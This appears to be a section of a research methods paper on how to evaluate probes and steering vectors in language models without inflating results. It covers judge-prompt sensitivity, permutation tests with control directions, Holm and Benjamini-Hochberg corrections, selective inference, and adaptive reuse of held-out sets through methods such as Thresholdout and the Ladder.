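Letting the model answer freely avoids the problem with answer letters but can change the conclusion. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for three behaviours on two Llama 2 chat models. Language models scored the open answers from 0 to 10, and the scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice effect (log-likelihood) | Open-answer effect (points out of 10, with 95% interval) |
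|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

In the multiple-choice test, the refusal vector looks as effective as the hallucination vector, but it did not make the models refuse more often in open answers. The sycophancy vector seems useless in multiple choice but works in open answers. The open-answer test used twice the steering strength, which may explain part of the sycophancy result but makes the refusal vector's failure more striking.

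Open-ended answers need a judge, and its judgments can depend on how its instruction is worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models two versions of the same request, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each version to separate the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The drop was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest drop. Steering studies often use short scales like this one.

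Other studies found that changes in individual verdicts may have little effect on the overall result. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a new judge prompt changed 24 of 300 verdicts, in no consistent direction. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording moved about 30% of scores by one point but left agreement with human raters largely stable. If a wording raises every score equally, the increase cancels out when a researcher subtracts the unsteered model's score, but leniency towards repetitive text does not cancel out, because steering makes such text more common. The greatest danger is that a researcher tries several judge prompts and keeps the one that shows the largest gain, which makes the judge prompt part of the candidate set, along with the layer and steering strength.

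Asking the same judge the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem, because repetition averages out the judge's random variation but not the effect of the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges answered ten questions 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts, and for several questions even the majority verdict changed with the prompt. In simulated ratings from Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), five runs of one prompt on one model raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Real judges will give different numbers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

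### Sampling framings and keeping some back

These results suggest treating framings as a sample, in the same way as questions:

1. Decide what has to stay the same, such as the task text and the judge's criteria, and what may vary, such as tone, order and layout. Write several framings for each side of the contrast. For judge prompts, Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, with two experts confirming that they are equivalent before any data collection.
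2. Set some framings aside at random for the test, along with some answer formats and judge instructions.
3. Cross the remaining framings around identical task text, so that each one from one side of the contrast meets each one from the other.
4. Choose the layer, strength and other settings by their average result over these framings, using the selection questions.
5. Freeze the settings and measure the result with the held-out framings on the test questions.
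6. Report the result for every framing, including the ones that failed. To estimate the uncertainty, resample the framings on each side as well as the questions.

The claim determines what to freeze in step 5. A developer who wants to deploy one probe or steering vector should freeze that direction and test it on prompts with new framings. A researcher who wants to compare models or recommend a method should freeze the settings and build new directions from the held-out framings.

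Noël used the second kind of test to check advice from an earlier version of the paper. That version recommended leaving the first and last layers out of the search because this seemed to make comparisons between models more reliable. On held-out framings, the interval for the change in reliability ran from −0.283 to +0.244, so leaving those layers out could make comparisons much less reliable or much more reliable, and Noël withdrew the advice.

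Extra framings take little compute for probes. Noël's main experiments, with 36 directions in each of ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Steering takes far more because the model has to generate new answers for every framing. A researcher with limited compute can tune on two or three framings and save the rest for the final test, when they have to run only one configuration.

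## Testing a selected effect against chance

After a sweep, a researcher needs to know whether the winning configuration works, or whether the best of that many useless ones would have scored as high. An ordinary p-value only measures how often one configuration picked in advance would do this well by luck. Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the configuration was picked in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that a 95% interval is right 95% of the time for any fixed candidate, but not for the candidate that scored highest. If 32 configurations are equally good and have independent errors, the winner's interval contains its true gain only 44% of the time, because this requires that none of the 32 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high (0.975³² ≈ 0.44). With 110 configurations, the figure is 6%.

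On a test set that played no part in the selection, the p-value and the interval are valid again, however many configurations the researcher tried. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out that the search can follow any rule, provided it uses nothing from the test data. A researcher may even reject a layer because its steered answers read oddly.

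Other methods are useful when there are too few questions to split, or when the researcher also wants to know whether a steering vector's effect depends on its direction or would come from any disturbance of the same size.

### Repeating the selection on shuffled labels

A permutation test can include the search itself. For a sweep of probes it works as follows:

1. Run the whole sweep on the real labels and record the highest score.
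2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that any link between activations and labels is accidental.
3. Run the whole sweep again, retraining every probe and repeating every choice, and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least the real one) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that this controls the false positive rate for any number of shuffles B, but that B limits how small p can be. The minimum is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

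Brain-imaging researchers, who test thousands of locations at once, have long used this method. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so the distribution of that score is enough to set the threshold. Each shuffle leaves the activations intact, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate an effective number of candidates.

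A sweep over three attention heads and six statements is small enough to work by hand. It uses each head's activation directly as a classifier and keeps the head with the highest AUROC.

| Statement | Label | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | True | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | True | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | False | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| E | False | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
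| F | False | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The sweep selects head 1, which has a perfect AUROC. There are 20 ways to label three of the six statements true, and only one gives head 1 a perfect AUROC, so a test of head 1 alone gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. But head 2 would be perfect if A, D and E were the true statements, and head 3 would be perfect if B, C and F were. The sweep would therefore find a perfect head under three of the 20 labellings, so the correct p-value is 3/20 = 0.15. If heads 1 and 3 had ranked the same three statements highest, only two labellings would count and p would be 0.10.

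The test should also account for choices about the analysis, such as which measure and cut-off to use. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B, selected by removing heads, were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. Shuffling the copying scores across the heads gave p = 0.0013. Taking the best result across three measures and three cut-offs in each shuffle raised p to 0.0133.

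Retraining a probe for every shuffle is fast with ridge regression, which fits a linear probe by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the labels, so the same matrix works for every shuffle. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether probes can detect that a benchmark leaked into training data, calculates this matrix once per layer, so each shuffle takes one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut requires a fixed penalty, so a researcher who tunes the penalty has to tune it again for each shuffle.

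Braun's results also show that leaving a step out of a test can lower the p-value. One result had p = 0.0075 when the test treated an estimated baseline as exact, and p = 0.0745 when it included the uncertainty in that baseline.

A shuffle test is valid only if the shuffle preserves structure that would exist even without the effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.777 between how easily a concept can be read out at a layer and how well steering works there. None of 10,000 shuffles of the steering effects across layers matched it. But neighbouring layers resemble one another, and shuffling removes that resemblance, so the test ignores it, as Billa acknowledges. Billa also reports a correlation of 0.507 after controlling for depth, but that control removes a steady trend across layers, not the similarity between neighbours. The relationship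 may well be real, but the p-values are too small. Shuffling labels among examples avoids the problem.

Even a valid permutation test shows only that the activations carry information about the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis, uncorrected for multiple tests, found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports an experiment with probes trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none of their scores differed significantly from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about which words are in a review, and a probe can use it. To claim that training created a representation, a researcher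 has to run the same sweep on randomised networks and compare the highest scores.

### Sending control directions through the sweep

To apply the permutation test to steering, a researcher rebuilds the vector from shuffled labels and generates new answers with it. This vector is a control direction, which has no information about the concept but goes through the same procedure as the real vector, with the same layers, strengths and quality rule. The researcher keeps each control's best score. If the real vector's best score beats the best score of every one of the 19 controls, p is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value that 19 controls allow. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls. For a sweep of 110 configurations, 19 controls add 2,090 steered runs.

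Freezing the layer and strength first, then running the controls only at that setting on the test set, takes far less compute. The comparison would be unfair on the selection data, as with random sets of attention heads. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this method for four models and seven behaviours, with 20 controls of each kind at each of 109 frozen settings. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while each kind of control averaged close to zero. The real vectors' average on the validation data was 0.125, so selection had added almost nothing to the measured effect.

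A researcher who cannot do more steered runs can test the sweep using the answers it has already produced. The researcher first records how much each configuration changed the score on each question relative to the unsteered model. A coin toss for each question then decides whether to reverse the sign of its changes in all configurations together. The researcher recalculates every configuration's gain, records the highest, and repeats the process from the coin tosses thousands of times. The method assumes that gains and losses would be equally likely if steering did nothing, a condition that *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls symmetric errors. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared layers of GPT-2 and Mistral as predictors of brain activity by randomly flipping the sign of each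 participant's differences. In a steering sweep, this test can show that the best gain is more than luck, but not that the vector's direction mattered.

The number of controls needed depends on their purpose. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five random vectors, and their results barely changed when they used any one of the five instead. For the original answer format, the average standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06. Five controls can therefore be enough to estimate the average effect of a random disturbance, but they are too few to produce a p-value below 1/6.

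A single random control is a weaker test still. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered an OLMo model's score for a category labelled "social" by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real direction's effect differed from the random one's by 18 to 34 points (p < 0.001). That p-value comes from comparing these two directions over repeated generations, so it does not show how often another random direction would do as well as the real one. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 random vectors for this reason. In several conditions, the selected vector's effect on pneumonia classification was not clearly outside the range of the random vectors' effects.

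### What each kind of control rules out

The table lists the main kinds of control direction. Off-target KL measures how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, using the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities.

| Control direction | How to build it | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | Draw a random vector and rescale it | Any disturbance of that size would do |
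| Random, same off-target KL | Also adjust its strength until it changes unrelated outputs equally | Any equally disruptive vector would do |
| From the main components | Draw a random mix of the directions in which activations vary most | Any push along the model's usual directions of variation would do |
| Sign-randomised | Reverse each pair's difference with probability one half, then average | The same examples would do without consistent labels |
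| Label-permuted | Shuffle labels across all examples and rebuild the vector | The same, for examples that do not come in pairs |

Raj's "label-shuffled" controls are sign-randomised in the sense used here, as were Noël's controls for evaluation awareness. In Raj's experiments, these controls were the hardest to beat. The real vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile at 72% of settings, compared with 84% for random vectors with the same off-target KL and 96% for random vectors of the same length. Raj treats these figures as descriptive because 20 draws are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile precisely.

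In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined why such controls lead to different conclusions. They tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, at layer 28, on 128 questions. They drew 320 controls from each of three families and adjusted every strength so that off-target KL was equal. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits. They required a corrected p-value below 0.01 against every family.

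| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched the real vector | Corrected p | Result | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass | 0% |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | Fail | 25% |

The last column explains much of the difference. The four controls that beat the real vector had cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close relatives of the vector they were meant to test. If the pairs in the fitting set differ mostly along one line, reversing some of them at random produces an average that still lies mostly along that line, pointing one way or the other. Rescaling then restores its strength. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical overlap as

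A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The standard deviation of the controls' cosine similarity is roughly A, which was 0.61 here against a measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so adding more pairs does not automatically reduce the overlap.

The p-value is still valid despite the overlap, but a failure supports a narrower conclusion. Four of 320 is rare, and the vector would have passed at a threshold of 0.05. The data support the claim that the vector has a larger effect than unrelated directions, but they are much weaker evidence that this exact direction is special. Random vectors produced about a quarter of its effect, controls with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 produced 73%, and those at about 0.7 produced 91%.

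Luo and colleagues also required the vector to avoid large harms on individual questions, which they measured by the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. That effect was −1.5 logits, and the vector failed the test against all three families. However, they had not measured how easily a good vector could pass.

A vector could beat every control without representing the intended concept. Luo and colleagues tested the same vector and one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 new facts, with the user either wrong or right, and scored each model in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which looks more like contradicting the user than respecting the facts.

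### Correcting for many tests

The p-values in the SteerCheck table include a Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive among m tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The raw values were 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Multiplying them by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.0093, 0.0062 and 0.0156, and the correction then raises the middle one to 0.0093. Luo and colleagues had started with 100 controls per family, which would have given even a perfect result a corrected p-value of 3/101, or 0.0297.

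This correction was stricter than necessary for their overall verdict. Holm guards against claiming success when one of several tests passes by luck. When a claim requires every test to pass, one lucky pass is not enough, so each test can use the uncorrected threshold. A hundred controls would then have been enough, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, just below 0.01. The verdict would have been the same without the correction, because Holm leaves the largest p-value unchanged here. The correction does make sense if each comparison is also a finding in its own right.

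Holm is also too strict when candidates are near-copies. For 32 layers whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, Holm requires the best layer to be about 3.0 standard errors above zero. A permutation test that records the maximum requires only about 2.2, because it accounts for the correlation.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among all reported findings. To hold that share to q, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most qi/m, and accepts every finding up to that rank. It suits mapping where a signal appears, because a few wrong entries do little harm. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), for example, uses it across layers. It gives weaker protection for any single entry, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a particular layer carries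 the signal.

For either method, m has to include everything the researcher tried. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide for brain-imaging studies, advises counting measurements and hypotheses as well as locations. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both directions of steering excluded zero at a strength of 4, but the Holm-corrected p-values were 0.0549. The correction was applied separately to the tests at each strength, so it did not account for the choice among six strengths, which the paper treats as descriptive.

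Neither correction is needed when a single frozen configuration is evaluated on a fresh test set, because there is only one test. The corrections also don't remove selection inflation from the winning score. The best result in a sweep can remain significant after a strict Holm correction even if its measured gain is several points too high.

### Conditioning on the selection

Selective inference tries to correct both the p-value and the estimate without setting data aside. It asks how likely the winner's score would be given that this configuration won. With independent, normally distributed scores, the winner must have scored above the runner-up, so if the winner has no true effect,

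p = (1 − Φ(z₁)) / (1 − Φ(z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the gains of the winner and runner-up in standard errors, and Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose the winner's gain is 3 standard errors, which has an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.001. If the runner-up's gain is 0.5 standard errors, the conditional p-value is 0.004. If it is 2, p is 0.06, and if it is 2.8, p is 0.53. A close runner-up removes nearly all the evidence, even if both configurations work. This is common in layer sweeps, where neighbours tend to score alike.

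The confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that they can become infinitely long when the best candidates are close. A hybrid method limits their length using an interval that covers all candidates at once. For 32 configurations, that interval extends about three standard errors either side of the estimate instead of two. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid keeps its guarantee on average over all possible winners, but not for the particular winner observed. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds some randomness to the selection. It reports shorter intervals than existing methods, with winners almost as good as those from ordinary selection, and suggests using the method for leaderboards and for a model's most predictive features.

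These methods are hard to apply to sweeps over generated text because they need a mathematical description of how the scores vary together and of every result that would have led to the same choice. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) notes that the selection must be "known and tractable". The selection in a steering sweep may depend on a judge's ratings on a short scale, a minimum fluency score, tie-breaking, a second round with more closely spaced steering strengths and a researcher's impression of the text. A permutation test needs only code that can repeat the search, and a data split works even if the search can't be repeated.

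### When splitting has more power

Splitting the data loses some information because the final test doesn't use the selection questions. Whether this reduces power depends on the alternative and on the candidates. The table shows the approximate chance of a significant result with 400 questions, a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and steering that changes correctness on 20% of questions. In the first case, errors are independent and 255 of the 256 configurations do nothing. In the second, errors have a correlation of 0.99.

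| Method | One of 256 configurations gains 10 points | All of 32 near-identical configurations gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 200 questions, test on 200 | 59% | 47% |
| Permutation test that repeats the selection, all 400 | 82% | 73% |
| Holm correction, all 400 | 82% | 30% |

Splitting does badly when one good configuration is hidden among many useless ones, because a researcher who selects on half the data often picks the wrong one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) calls the result a "noisy winner". When the candidates are nearly identical, splitting does better than Holm, since any choice is a good one and the test needs no correction. It also tends to do better than conditional inference then, because a close runner-up does not affect the test.

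The permutation test has the most power in both cases, but a significant result shows only that something in the sweep works. A split also gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen configuration's gain. For steering, a permutation test with 19 controls uses 20 times as much compute as the sweep alone. If new questions are easy to get, a larger test set is usually a better use of that compute.

Data carving recovers some of the statistical power that data splitting loses. The researcher selects an effect using one part of the data, then tests it using the rest, plus whatever information the selection left unused in the first part. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) proves that carving is more powerful than splitting when both divide the data the same way. But carving also needs a tractable description of the selection, so it is seldom practical for sweeps over generated text.

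### Resampling questions instead of answers

All these tests give wrong results if they treat related items as independent. If each question has m answers whose errors have a correlation of r, the true standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times the naive one. With TruthfulQA's seven or so pairs per question, a correlation of 0.5 would double the standard error.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole questions. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, includes every answer to each one with and without steering, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains is the confidence interval. Raj kept each item's steered and unsteered results together in this way. For open-ended answers, Raj gave the same 72 prompts to four models and resampled prompts, because the 276 usable sets of answers were not independent.

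This interval describes one frozen probe or steering vector. It does not include the variation from fitting a new one, so it is too narrow for a claim about the method. In Braun's simulations without data leakage, a test that resampled items but kept the probe fixed gave a false positive up to 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A permutation test that refitted the probe did so 2% to 2.5% of the time.

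Permutation tests have to keep the same groups intact. If all the items in a group share a label, the researcher shuffles labels between groups. In a sign-flip test, each group gets one random sign that applies to all its items. The number of groups then limits how small the p-value can be, however many items each group contains. The test set for APAVA, the Alzheimer's dataset in the study of brain recordings, has 159 windows from four people. If two of the four have the disease, there are six ways to assign the diagnoses, so a permutation test that shuffles them can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

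## Using the same held-out set more than once

A test set gives an unbiased score for one frozen configuration. Suppose the score is disappointing, so the researcher reads some of the steered answers, sees that the model has become repetitive, lowers the steering strength and runs the same questions again. The second score is no longer a fair estimate, because the questions have influenced the configuration. Using held-out data again after earlier results from it have shaped the analysis is called adaptive reuse, and with each round the test set works more like training data.

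Adaptive reuse can also happen across papers. Li and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA to choose 48 heads and a strength of 15. Anyone who adopts those values and tests on TruthfulQA is using settings tuned on the same benchmark, even if they run only one configuration.

### A fixed list and an adaptive sequence

The worst that reuse can do depends on whether the researcher wrote down the configurations before seeing any results. For a single configuration chosen without the test data, Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on n questions differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). For a fixed list of k configurations, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

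ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 817 questions, 256 configurations and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln(10,240)/1,634), or about 0.075. So with 95% confidence, all 256 measured accuracies are within about 7.5 points of their true values.

Now suppose the researcher asks 50 yes-or-no questions of the test set, such as "Did that change help?", and lets each answer decide what to try next. The final configuration depends on the test data, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. But there are only 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each leads a researcher with a settled way of working to one final configuration. Those 2⁵⁰ configurations form a fixed list, because the test data determine only which of them the researcher reaches. Putting k = 2⁵⁰ into the formula gives

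ε = √((ln 40 + 50 ln 2) / 1,634) ≈ 0.153

or about 15 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general version of this argument, in which the risk grows with the number of different things the researcher could have been told. Exact scores therefore do more damage than yes-or-no answers, since an accuracy on 817 questions can take 818 values.

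| What the researcher learns from 817 questions | Possible final configurations | Largest error at 95% confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 50 configurations listed in advance | 50 | 6.8 |
| Scores of 256 configurations listed in advance | 256 | 7.5 |
| 50 yes-or-no answers, each shaping the next step | 2⁵⁰ | 15.3 |
| 5 exact accuracies, each shaping the next step | 818⁵ | 15.1 |
| 50 exact accuracies, each shaping the next step | 818⁵⁰ | 45.6 |

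These figures are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller. If 256 configurations had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the best would look only 4.9 points too good on average. The adaptive figures are looser still, because they allow for a researcher whose every possible path ends at a different configuration with its own independent error. (The limits are for accuracies. For a gain over the unsteered model they are twice as large, since each question can then count as −1, 0 or +1.)

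Someone who deliberately exploits the test set can still inflate the score far more than a sweep does. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then gives each question the answer that most of the kept sets gave. On 817 questions with two options each, 500 random submissions would produce a final set of answers that scores about 67%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The best single submission of the 500 would score only about 55%. The attack combines many small chance gains, so its inflation grows with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n). Researchers would not do this on purpose, but adding attention heads one at a time and keeping each one that raises the test score accumulates chance gains in much the same way.

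### Differential privacy and Thresholdout

An earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), analyzes how many items are needed to answer m questions accurately when each question can depend on earlier answers. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number of items grows only with the logarithm of m. If the questions are adaptive and answered with plain averages, it can grow in proportion to m, which is no better than collecting a new test set for each question. Adding random noise to every answer reduces the growth to roughly √m.

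Adding noise to the held-out results helps because it can make them differentially private. Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. Here the records are test questions, so each question has little influence on the results or on anything the researcher decides after reading them. This limits overfitting because a configuration can fit the quirks of particular questions only if those quirks affected how the researcher chose it.

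Thresholdout, from the group's second paper, applies this idea to a held-out set. It works as follows:

1. The researcher has full access to the fitting set but can consult the held-out set only through Thresholdout, which starts with a threshold, a noise level and a budget.
2. The researcher proposes something to measure, such as a probe's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates it on both sets.
3. If the two values differ by less than the threshold, which is itself slightly randomised, Thresholdout returns the value from the fitting set. The researcher learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
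4. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 10,000 fitting items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 variables, none of which was related to the label. An analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined 500 of them in a simple vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst consulted the held-out set through Thresholdout, this overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

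The danger is much greater with less data, and many probing datasets have only a few hundred examples. Each useless variable that passes the check has a correlation of about 1.5/√n with the labels of the n held-out items, or 0.015 for 10,000 items and 0.076 for 400. A vote of 500 such variables would score about 96% on 400 held-out items, by the same arithmetic that gives 63% in the original experiment.

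Thresholdout is least useful at that size. Its published guarantee requires about a million held-out items to answer ten questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Ten separate test sets of 300 items each would provide the same assurance. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than the proof requires, including a threshold of 4 points. That was eight standard errors for an accuracy on 10,000 items. On 400 items, eight standard errors is 20 points, which is far too coarse for steering gains of a few points.

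### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where it is enough to know the best score so far. When a competitor submits a new model, the Ladder compares its score with that competitor's previous best. It publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores on the same items.

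This limits what competitors can learn, because each improvement makes the next one harder to achieve by luck. Random submissions improve the best score only about ln k times in k attempts. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of their attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. When they also reran 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

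The guarantee is again too weak for small datasets. With 817 questions and 50 submissions, the published bound allows an error of about 34 points, even with the best choice of margin. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the weakness by simulating 120 samples, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final scoring, with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. To attack the leaderboard, they submitted a model for each feature, kept the feature responsible for the last improvement, tried adding each of the others to it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The leaderboard error fell to about 0.4, while the true error was close to 1.

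This attack took nearly 10,000 submissions. No competition would allow that many, but a script can easily make them. Greedy forward selection is also a standard way to build a set of heads or features, so a researcher could do the same thing unintentionally. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the problem by publishing a resampled version of the score, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

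### Answering only pass or fail

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler method that works on small datasets. The researcher may explore one part of the data freely, but learns only whether each hypothesis passes a fixed test on the held-out part, not its score or p-value. The researcher stops after a small number of passes. If the researcher tests at most s hypotheses, stops at the k-th pass and uses a significance threshold of p for each, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis is at most sᵏp.

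For k = 1, this is the ordinary Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of s tests, even though the researcher chose each hypothesis after seeing the previous result. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the researcher could have listed all s hypotheses in advance by assuming that each test would fail. Therefore, only s configurations are possible. In the earlier example of 50 yes-or-no answers, stopping at the first "yes" reduces the number of possible configurations from 2⁵⁰ to 50 and the largest error from 15.3 points to 6.8.

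The table applies the rule at an overall false-positive rate of 5% to a steering method tested on 408 questions. As before, steering changes correctness on 20% of questions, so the standard error is 2.2 points.

| Maximum number of tests | Gain needed if stopping at the first pass, in points | Gain needed if stopping at the second pass, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | – |
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
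| 100 | 7.3 | 9.8 |

Twenty attempts therefore reduce sensitivity by less than three points, provided the researcher sees only "pass" or "fail". A script that prints only that word can enforce this. The measured gain of a configuration that passes is still likely to be too high, because a configuration is more likely to pass when chance raises its score. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another held-out set for reporting p-values, and the size of a gain should also be measured on a separate set.

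### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

Most of the evidence indicates that years of tuning models against the same public test sets have not inflated their scores as badly as the theory suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but their ranking was almost unchanged, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If adaptive reuse had produced the progress, recent models should have lost most of their advantage on the new images. The lower scores more likely come from differences between the old and new images.

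Kaggle competitions provide a broader check. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set during the competition, but their final ranking depends on a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues' first paper had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of it. Even among the best submissions, public accuracy typically exceeded private accuracy by less than a percentage point, if at all. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

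Part of the explanation may be that competing models make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models share most of their errors, testing another one adds little chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested with the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, that researchers who only check whether a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

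Some of these reasons also apply to steering and probing, where configurations probably share many errors. But a fourfold difference in the number of candidates has little effect. In the bound for 817 questions, reducing the number of configurations from 256 to 64 lowers the largest error only from 7.5 points to 6.9.

The size of the test set matters more. By the standard calculation in Mania and colleagues' paper, 50,000 images are enough to measure over 250,000 models to within one point with 95% confidence, as long as nobody chose the models adaptively. A single configuration at the same accuracy already has a standard error of 1.5 points on 817 questions. Real differences between image classifiers were also large compared with the noise, while many steering papers report gains of a few points. Mania and colleagues mention evidence that having many classes also protects a benchmark. ImageNet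 has 1,000 classes, while many steering tests have two possible answers.

The exceptions in the Kaggle study look more like interpretability datasets. One competition with a large gap between public and private scores had a public test set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers, because small test sets are easier to overfit and give noisier scores. The study therefore provides good reason to trust benchmarks with many thousands of independent items, but little evidence about those with a few hundred.

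### Loops that reuse their own test

Automated systems can reuse a small dataset far more often than a person would. Hu and Tang's formula for selection inflation covers one round of choosing, but they also ran complete loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. Every round of a loop used the same set of 16, 64 or 256 questions for selection, and they measured true performance on 600 others. They wrote down their main hypotheses before the runs and repeated each condition eight times, on tasks that included classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

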